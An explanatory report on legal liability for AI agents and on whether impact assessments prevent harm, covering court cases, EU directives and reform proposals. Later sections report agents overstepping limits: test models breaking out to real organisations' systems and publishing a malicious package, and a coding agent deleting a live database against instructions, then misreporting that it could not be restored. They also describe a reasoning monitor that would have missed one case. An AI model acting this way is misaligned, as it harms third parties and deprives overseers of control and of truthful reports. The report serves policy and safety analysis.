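*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) recounts that Air Canada, in its defense against Moffatt's claim, argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found for Moffatt, holding the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

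The decision is final, but it does not bind other courts. It applies to agents only by analogy, because the chatbot answered questions and could not change a booking. An agent with access to the payment system might have sent Moffatt the refund, and the airline would have had to sue to get it back. Reliance would also be harder to prove if the passenger's own agent had read the false answer, because the court would have to decide whether it is reasonable to let one program rely on another.

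### The defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, abolished this kind of defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), a summary of a law firm's analysis, the rule covers everyone in the supply chain.

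AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, and defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. Suppose a Californian employer's agent wrongly rejects an applicant. The firm that supplied the software cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent decided alone, but it can argue that the employer entered the wrong requirement or that the applicant would not have got the job anyway.

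Connecticut has a narrower rule under SB 5, in force since October 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

### Negligence

In a negligence claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to take it, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Agents make carelessness and causation particularly hard to prove.

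One way of thinking about carelessness comes from the American case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely have the numbers to calculate this, but the formula shows which checks they might expect. Suppose 1% of the agent's lists of requirements contain a mistake that makes the best applicant miss out on a job worth €12,000 more to them than their present one. The expected loss is then €120 per vacancy. At €40 an hour, a recruiter's 12-minute check of the list costs €8, so skipping it looks careless. Reviewing all 2,000 of the agent's actions would take 40 hours and cost €1,600, so the city could reasonably decide against it.

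The standard of care also changes over time. PYMNTS reports the law firm's warning that conduct that seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are established. An organisation that gives an agent a powerful access token now has less excuse than PocketOS had in April 2026.

Courts in many countries ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Causation is harder to prove, because the applicant usually needs the agent's trajectory and often a replay, but controls neither.

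A rejected job applicant's biggest problem in a negligence claim is that English and German courts generally do not award damages for purely financial loss, apart from exceptions such as careless statements. A missed job is a purely financial loss, so the applicant would probably do better under discrimination or data protection law.

### Liability for those who act for you

An employer is usually liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. The claimant has to show that an employee committed a wrong and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the job. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong that would make the employer liable in this way.

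Claimants can get round this by arguing that the agent's act was the organisation's own, as the tribunal treated it in *Moffatt*, or by finding a careless person behind it. If a recruiter released 200 decisions without opening any of them, the city would be liable for the recruiter's carelessness. A gap remains where everyone involved took reasonable care but the agent did something that would be a wrong if a person did it. Schneier would close it by having the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because otherwise companies would have a reason to replace people with software that absolves them of mistakes.

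The user's permission does not always protect the agent's provider. In March 2026 a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request. The court found that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the access. The case concerns a statute against computer misuse, not compensation for an injured person. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was before an appeal court. The city should consider this ruling before its agent searches a professional networking site through a recruiter's account.

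### False statements about other people

In a judgment dated 28 May, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop publishing false statements that its AI had written about two German publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). When the companies searched for their own business together with the German word for a scam, Google's "AI Overview", a summary above the search results, linked them with subscription traps and frequent name changes. The companies said the AI had confused them with unrelated businesses.

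They complained in early February. Google replied that it could not handle complaints at that address and sent them to an online form, then asked for more information three weeks later. In court, Google argued that a search engine only displays other people's information and is therefore liable only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation.

The court held Google directly liable because the summary was Google's own content. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries used their own wording, that they contained claims found in no source, and that the victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. The companies had asked for an injunction, so the court did not award damages, but Google may have to pay up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The court also found that the AI Act did not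 help the companies, since at most it let them complain to a regulator.

Other German courts may not follow this reasoning. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims about AI search results, finding that users understand the summaries as information from other websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The two courts applied different areas of law, so the rulings do not directly conflict. The Munich ruling is interim, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that Google would appeal.

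Google's summaries only answer a query, so they are not AI agents, but the court's reasons fit the attack on Scott Shambaugh fairly well, because that agent also wrote in its own words and he says it invented some of its claims. The harder question is whom to sue. Google built the system, ran it and published the result, while several companies and an anonymous operator filled these roles in Shambaugh's case. The law on this may develop further in Ontario, Canada, where the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because its AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

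### The new EU Product Liability Directive

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The EU has had such a law since 1985, but people long disputed whether software was a product. Under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, it is. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies put on the market after that date, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones.

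The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, security against attack, and the effect of the product's ability to learn or gain new features. The company that sells the agent is liable as manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model can be liable as the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies an agent and then puts it into use can also become liable as a manufacturer.

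A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update, or the lack of a safety update, within the manufacturer's control. But it can use a "state of the art" defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, unless national law removes that defence. This defence could cause many disputes about agents, because providers may argue that nobody could have predicted a particular behaviour.

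Suppose a family's agent deletes their only copies of ten years of photographs while tidying a disk. They could use the new rules as follows:

1. **Disclosure:** The family shows enough to make the claim plausible, such as the time of the deletion and the task they gave the agent. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, including the trajectory, while protecting trade secrets.
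2. **Presumption of defect:** If the provider does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It does the same if the agent breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this damage, or if there was an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.
3. **Presumption for complex cases:** If the family receives the trajectory but proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, they need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
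4. **Rebuttal:** The provider can disprove any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that a family member deleted the files.

These rules will leave out many victims of agents. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. Its preamble excludes claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination, so a rejected applicant will rarely have a claim under it. PocketOS could not have used the directive either, because it is a company and lost business data. Free, open-source software supplied outside a business is also exempt, and this exemption may cover OpenClaw.

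The delay to the AI Act weakens the presumption about safety rules, because a claimant cannot cite breaches such as missing logs until the requirements for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

### The directive that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims, including claims for discrimination. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence. If the claimant proved a relevant fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. Both rules would have helped a rejected applicant. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

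*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, have called for new rules since agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. They argue that the incidents exposed gaps in the law that leave people and businesses without full protection. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly replied that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a right to compensation, so her reply does not address how victims would be compensated.

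### Discrimination law and *Mobley v. Workday*

In Europe, a rejected applicant would normally bring a discrimination claim against the employer. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dekker* (1990) that an employer can be liable for sex discrimination without being at fault, so the city could not defend itself by showing that it chose its agent carefully.

*Mobley v. Workday* is about whether the software company can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's recruitment software and says he was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday argued that US discrimination laws cover employers, not software vendors.

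*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) rejected that argument. The federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. If so, Workday could be liable as their legal agent, whether software or people did that job.

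Judge Rita Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects every applicant who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it do not know this. The employers would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the law did not cover vendors, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought the statutes included the word "agent" to close this gap. She still dismissed Mobley's own claim of intentional discrimination, because he had not alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate, but the disparate impact claims went ahead.

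In May 2025 the court let people over 40 join a collective action against Workday for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did. On 22 June 2026 it also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that, under these claims, Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. The court also let one applicant argue that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. According to court filings cited by Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software. Workday denies discriminating and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

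On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and refuse permission for wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" and argues that there is no evidence the AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not switched the features on. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

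The three features in dispute compare a CV with a job advertisement, measure how well an application fits, and suggest past applicants to recruiters. They are not AI agents in the sense of choosing their own steps. The 2024 order distinguishes software that takes part in the decision from software that applies the employer's criteria "in a rote way". An agent that writes its own list of requirements, scores applicants and sends the rejections clearly does more than apply criteria by rote, so its provider may be easier to sue than Workday. Good logs would also address Workday's point about evidence, because they record which applicants the agent scored.

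### Data protection

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people compensation for financial or other harm caused by a breach of the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the claimant must prove the breach, the harm and the link between them, but that the harm does not have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. To avoid liability, the controller then has to prove that it was not responsible.

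The city could be liable if its agent read a bus driver's sickness record while screening the driver for promotion, even if the city had told the agent not to open personnel files. In *juris* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot escape liability just because someone acting under its authority made a mistake or disobeyed instructions. That case was about people, but it would be odd if a controller could avoid liability by giving the same work to software.

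The provider, as a processor, is liable only if it breached the GDPR's duties for processors or acted outside the controller's instructions. It is unclear whether an agent that ignores an instruction puts its provider in breach. The provider could argue that it supplied the software as agreed and that the city ran it. If the city and the provider are both responsible for the same harm, the driver can claim the full amount from either, and they then divide the cost between themselves.

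A private person can also be a controller. The GDPR exempts household activities, but in *Lindqvist* (2003), which applied the earlier data protection law, the Court of Justice held that publishing personal data on the open internet is not a household activity. A hobbyist in the EU whose agent publishes an article about a named reviewer might therefore be liable under data protection law, even though the AI Act does not treat the hobbyist as a deployer.

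### One mistake and four possible defendants

In the housing officer example, the agent dropped "or equivalent experience" from the requirements. Suppose the experienced applicant who lost out is 58. Older people are less likely to have a degree, so the mistake may be indirect age discrimination. The UK Supreme Court accepted a related argument in *Homer* (2012), where an employee close to retirement could not finish a law degree in time to benefit from a new pay grade.

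| Possible defendant | Best argument against it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| City (deployer) | Indirect discrimination, and an automated decision without proper safeguards | Few; it has to justify the requirement, and its own advertisement contradicts it |
| Software firm (agent provider) | It designed an agent that can reject people on the basis of an unchecked list | Most European employment claims are against employers, and the loss is purely financial |
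| Model developer | Its model misread a simple sentence | The developer did not build the hiring process, and all models make some mistakes |
| Recruiter (user) | The recruiter approved the result | The screen did not show the mistake, and the employer normally pays for its staff |

The city is clearly the best target for the applicant's claim. The model developer is the hardest to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) likewise argues that the gaps in liability for agents mainly concern developers. A negligence claim against the model developer would be stronger if the developer had known for months that its model often dropped the second half of an "or" condition and told nobody. If the recruiter had typed "graduates only" into the instructions, the software firm would probably bear no responsibility.

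The applicant may still decide not to sue. Suppose the job was worth €12,000 more than the applicant's present one, and they had a 25% chance of getting it. A court that compensates lost chances would value this at €3,000, while one that requires proof that they would probably have got the job would award nothing for it. If the mistake affected 60 applicants, only one of them could have had the job, so their average loss was at most €200. Such small losses are a good reason for collective actions like the one against Workday, and they mean the threat of individual lawsuits may do little to make employers careful.

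#### How contracts shift the cost

Suppose the city settles for €3,000 and spends another €15,000 on lawyers and an investigation. Its contract requires the software firm to pay two thirds of any loss caused by the agent's errors, up to €10,000. Two thirds of €18,000 is €12,000, so the firm pays the €10,000 maximum and the city pays the remaining €8,000. The firm could try to recover its share from the model developer, but the developer's standard terms may well exclude this.

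None of these terms bind the applicant. PYMNTS quotes the law firm's advice that such clauses "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may look closely when whoever controlled the agent tries to disclaim responsibility. The new Product Liability Directive also forbids manufacturers from excluding or limiting their liability to injured people.

Contracts can affect access to evidence as well as money. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because Workday's contract left ownership of the data with the customers. People suing a provider may therefore have to collect records from hundreds of employers. The logging and replay terms that help the city explain a decision would also help it show that the firm was responsible for a mistake.

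### What an assessment proves in court

An impact assessment is evidence, and either side can use it.

| State of the assessment | How it helps the city | How it helps the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, and the city carried out its measures | Shows that the city took care | Shows that the city could foresee the risk |
| Complete, but the city ignored its measures | Hardly at all | Shows that the city knew of the risk and did nothing |
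| Written after the complaint | May show that the city corrected the problem | Suggests that nobody considered the risk before launch |
| Missing, although the law required it | Not at all | Shows a breach of duty, but not what caused the harm |

A completed assessment does not protect the city against claims that do not depend on fault, such as indirect discrimination. It helps most in negligence claims and in disputes with the software firm. A sentence in the assessment such as "the agent may turn flexible requirements into strict ones; a recruiter will check each list" would help the city if recruiters did the checks, but would be very damaging if they did not.

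In *Bridges* (2020), a case about police use of live facial recognition, the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's data protection impact assessment (DPIA) was inadequate because it had wrongly concluded that the system respected people's privacy rights. The police had also breached their equality duty by never checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's secrecy about its training data as an excuse. Facial recognition is not an AI agent, but a public body that relies on its supplier's assurances about an agent could lose in court for the same reason.

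An applicant rarely wins the case just because an assessment is missing. Failing to carry out a required DPIA can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, but an applicant seeking compensation still has to show that the breach harmed them. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a controller's failure to keep a register of its processing does not by itself make that processing unlawful. The Court could take the same view of a missing DPIA, although a DPIA protects people more directly. The applicant would have to argue that a proper assessment would have led the city to check the list.

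In the United States, a company may be able to keep its bias-testing data secret. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 ruling that Workday did not have to disclose such data. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the results to a regulator. The court held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. A company can therefore advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say they were victims of bias. However, Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, according to PYMNTS.

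The reasoning would probably not protect an assessment that a company writes to comply with regulations. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) goes to an authority, so it would fail the American test on that ground alone. In the EU, the new product liability rules also mean that a court may presume a defect if a company withholds relevant documents. Some lawyers may advise clients to write down as little as possible, but then the organisation has no record of the care it took.

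### Proposals for reform

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changes that would make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Many people share this aim but disagree about how to achieve it.

#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever deploys or provides an agent would pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The European Parliament proposed this in 2020 for operators of high-risk AI, capping compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some other serious losses.

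Supporters of strict liability argue that negligence law lets companies avoid paying for some of the harm they cause. Suppose an agent brings a company €20,000 a year and, even with reasonable care, causes €30,000 of harm to other people. Under negligence law, the company pays for none of that harm and keeps using the agent. Under strict liability, it would lose €10,000 a year and stop. Victims would also not have to work out who made which mistake.

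Opponents reply that strict liability works better for explosions than for recruitment. A blast is clearly harmful, but employers lawfully reject people every day, so a court would still have to decide which rejections were wrongful. Small companies might abandon useful agents for fear of claims. And if an agent prevents more harm than it causes, making its owner pay for the harm without rewarding the benefit could discourage a safer way of working. These objections are weaker for agents that can move money, control machinery or delete data, because the harm they cause is easier to recognise.

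#### Negligence with duties fitted to agents

Legislators could instead keep negligence and define what reasonable care means for an agent. The duties might include restricting permissions, keeping logs, requiring approval for irreversible actions and stopping the agent after a warning. If a claimant proved a breach, courts would presume that it caused the harm, much as the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have required.

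Holding companies liable only when they breach a fixed set of duties would reward careful companies and give courts something definite to check. It would also leave victims without compensation when an agent causes harm even though everyone took care. Fixed duties also go out of date quickly, and some companies would do only what the duties required.

Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, reports a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to vary the rules according to an AI system's risk and whether someone can answer for it. They borrow the categories from medieval English animal law:

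| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot, whose owner corrects and pays for mistakes | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have modified, which the law mostly tolerates |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients, with closer regulation of its owner | Wolf: agents that earn money and create other agents without real oversight |

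The city's recruitment agent would fall in the pit bull category because it affects people's livelihoods and has an owner. The agent that attacked Shambaugh is harder to classify because its owner was anonymous and its risk depended on its tools. The categories are therefore most useful if a regulator can reclassify an agent when its permissions change.

#### Compulsory insurance

Liability is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Suppose a company with €1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing €10 million of damage. The expected damage is €100,000 a year, but the company can lose at most €1 million, so its own expected loss is €10,000 a year. It has little financial reason to spend €50,000 a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would prevent twice that amount in expected damage.

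If insurance were compulsory, as it is for cars, victims would be paid and the company would pay a premium closer to the full €100,000. The insurer could also charge less for agents with narrow permissions and good logs. But insurers need data on past losses, and a single fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. Some are already more cautious, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm caused by generative AI. If the law required cover that nobody sold, it would in effect ban the agents, so governments might have to start with a few high-risk uses or provide a public fund for extreme losses.

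#### Legal personhood

The most disputed proposal is to let some AI systems be sued in their own name. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. Supporters point out that companies are legal persons too, despite having no minds. Victims could claim directly against an agent's own registered assets or insurance, without having to work out which of several organisations was at fault.

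More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 opposing legal personality for AI systems. If an agent were a legal person, its deployer could give it only €1,000 in assets, and victims of any harm it caused could claim no more than that. Companies can also be underfunded, but a court can question or disqualify their directors. The European Parliament concluded in its 2020 proposal that AI systems do not need legal personality, and Idaho and Utah have since prohibited it. Compulsory insurance could give victims most of the protection that legal personality is meant to provide, while keeping a person or company legally responsible for the agent.

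## Do impact assessments prevent harm in practice?

Lawsuits and insurance pay people after an agent has harmed them. An impact assessment is supposed to prevent the harm, which it can do only if somebody carries it out, it finds the fault, and somebody with authority acts on the finding:

share of harms prevented = share of systems assessed × share of faults found × share of found faults fixed

In a hypothetical case where organisations assess 60% of the systems they should, find half of the serious faults in those systems and fix 80% of the faults they find, they would prevent 24% of the harms (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). Nobody seems to have measured all three of these rates for any assessment duty. There also seems to be no controlled comparison of similar projects with and without an assessment. The evidence consists of compliance counts, individual cases and, since July 2026, detailed accounts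 of failures at companies that test their systems more thoroughly than most.

### How many assessments anyone can find

Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 is the easiest to check from outside, because employers have to publish their bias audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audit results and notices to candidates. The students found audit results from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

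The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, reads the law narrowly, or is ignoring it. The published audits are probably not typical, since an employer with a poor ratio has a reason not to publish it.

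City officials did little to find out more. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received two complaints in about two years. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

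Canada's federal departments have to publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments. In April 2024 the Canadian Press reported that the public register had 18 entries, while academic researchers had counted about 300 federal projects that used AI. Not all of those projects needed an assessment, because the directive that requires them covers only systems that make or assist administrative decisions, and it exempts many older ones. But people outside the government cannot easily work out how many of the unlisted projects did need one.

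DPIAs are almost certainly far more common, but the GDPR does not require controllers to publish them. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) found 45 studies of how organisations use privacy assessments. Only four were quantitative, and the researchers concluded that there was still too little evidence that the assessments work.

### What agent developers publish

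An organisation that assesses an agent depends on what the developer tells it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be the latest edition, records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of which cover safety, evaluation and social impact. Staufer, Feng and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in those eight fields (56%).

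| What the researchers looked for | Agents |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 of 30 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 of 30 |
| A safety report on the agent, not only on its model | 4 of 30 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 of 30 |

Platforms for building business agents, the kind of product the city would buy, had the largest gaps. They lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants. The companies that make these platforms mostly treat safety as a matter of security certificates and legal compliance. HubSpot, for example, reports an outside firm's attempt to break into its platform but does not publish the method or the results.

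Staufer and colleagues call this pattern "a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which companies publish general principles and disclose only selected evidence. That seems a fair description of what buyers can see, particularly where a developer publishes capability scores but no safety results. It does not show that developers skipped the tests, because the researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents, and a business customer may get more information under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

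Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Anthropic was also one of the companies whose models broke into outside systems in 2026, so a developer can disclose a lot and still miss a serious fault.

### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three cases in which Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations. In August the company found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

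All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with one of the same models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time.

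| Model and tester | What happened | Step that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | In four runs, it attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Checking what the agent could reach, and whether the invented name belonged to anyone |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it | Blocking outside access, and watching for actions that nobody can undo |
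| Internal research model, Anthropic | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Monitoring network traffic |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic | It broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task | Giving the agent a way to stop |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI | In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations | Asking whether the test needed internet access |
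| Several models, OpenAI | They escaped through an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face | Monitoring, since no inventory could list an unknown flaw |

Anthropic had assessed its models before release, and the safety tests that caused the harm were part of that work. Neither of its accounts mentions a similar assessment of the test environments or of the outsiders they might affect. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before the tests began, watched the logs live, and reviewed the records more thoroughly.

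The assumption about internet access matters most because an ordinary questionnaire would not have shown that it was wrong. Everyone involved would have honestly answered that the agent could not reach the internet. Trying to open an outside website from inside the test environment would have tested the assumption in minutes. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

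Monitoring could have limited the damage. The PocketOS deletion took seconds, but these runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone reading the network logs daily might have stopped the longest ones partway through. But nobody noticed the January incident for about seven months, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything either.

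A better inventory would probably not have helped OpenAI, because the company had already foreseen that a model might try to reach outside systems. It had built a barrier to prevent this, but the barrier had a flaw that nobody knew about. An assessment can only prepare for an unknown flaw by assuming that a barrier may fail and adding a second safeguard, such as an alarm when traffic leaves the test network.

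### An explanation that lasted six weeks

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation on 9 September, after rerunning the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. Clearer evidence that its environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults in its models, biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing a task. It also says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' stated reasoning.

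*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms of Anthropic by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that the company also gave Congress the earlier explanation, in a letter blaming the misconfiguration rather than "misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company could have handled this better.

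Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. When it later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet is hard to predict.

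Anthropic also tested whether its current safeguards would have caught the three incidents from its July report. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. Assessors who list "monitoring" as a safeguard should therefore state what the monitor reads and whether anyone has tested it on a past failure. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes other changes the company made in August.

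### A deleted database

Ordinary commercial users have had similar trouble with much simpler tasks. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it.

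Lemkin's instruction was only text, and the agent's account still had permission to delete. An inventory comparing what the task needed with what the account allowed would have revealed the excess permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation has long been normal practice in software development, so Replit could have introduced it before the incident. Neither Replit nor Lemkin is publicly known to have assessed the agent, and Lemkin, who was trying out a new product, had no legal duty to do so.

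In April 2026, nine months after the Replit case was widely reported, a different agent deleted the PocketOS database under much the same conditions. Publicity about one company's mistake evidently does not ensure that other companies check their own agents' permissions.

### Projects that changed after an assessment

The best examples of assessments working come from buyers with bargaining power. In 2018 the Dutch Ministry of Justice commissioned a DPIA of Microsoft Office, which the government used on about 300,000 computers. The assessment found eight high risks, mainly because Office was sending Microsoft detailed data about its users without properly informing them. The ministry negotiated changes to the contract and the software, and a second assessment in 2019 found that no known high risks remained in the main desktop version.

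SURF, which buys IT for Dutch universities, did much the same with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In December 2024 it advised its members not to use Copilot for the time being. After Microsoft made changes, a new assessment in September 2025 found two medium risks remaining. A single university, or the city, could hardly have got Microsoft to make these changes alone, so public bodies have good reason to share assessments.

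An assessment can also lead an organisation to drop a project. Amsterdam spent several years on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate (Guo, Geiger and Braun, *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, 2025). The city tested the model for bias, adjusted it, and consulted a council of benefit recipients, who opposed it. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, the adjusted model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others and did not reduce the number of people investigated, so the city abandoned it.

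It isn't clear how much the assessment contributed to Amsterdam's decision to stop. The pilot supplied the decisive evidence, and a city that had run the pilot without an assessment might have stopped too. Amsterdam had, however, chosen its fairness measures beforehand, and its managers were willing to lose the money already spent. These cases are also not a fair sample, because people write about assessments that changed something, while those that approved a harmful system usually go unpublished.

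Some organisations launch a programme before they have completed its impact assessment. The UK government launched its Test and Trace programme for COVID-19 in England in May 2020 and admitted that July that it had not completed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for the whole programme.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, lists its limitations and includes a review by the company's own model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186 pages, points out that the company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for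 eleven months.

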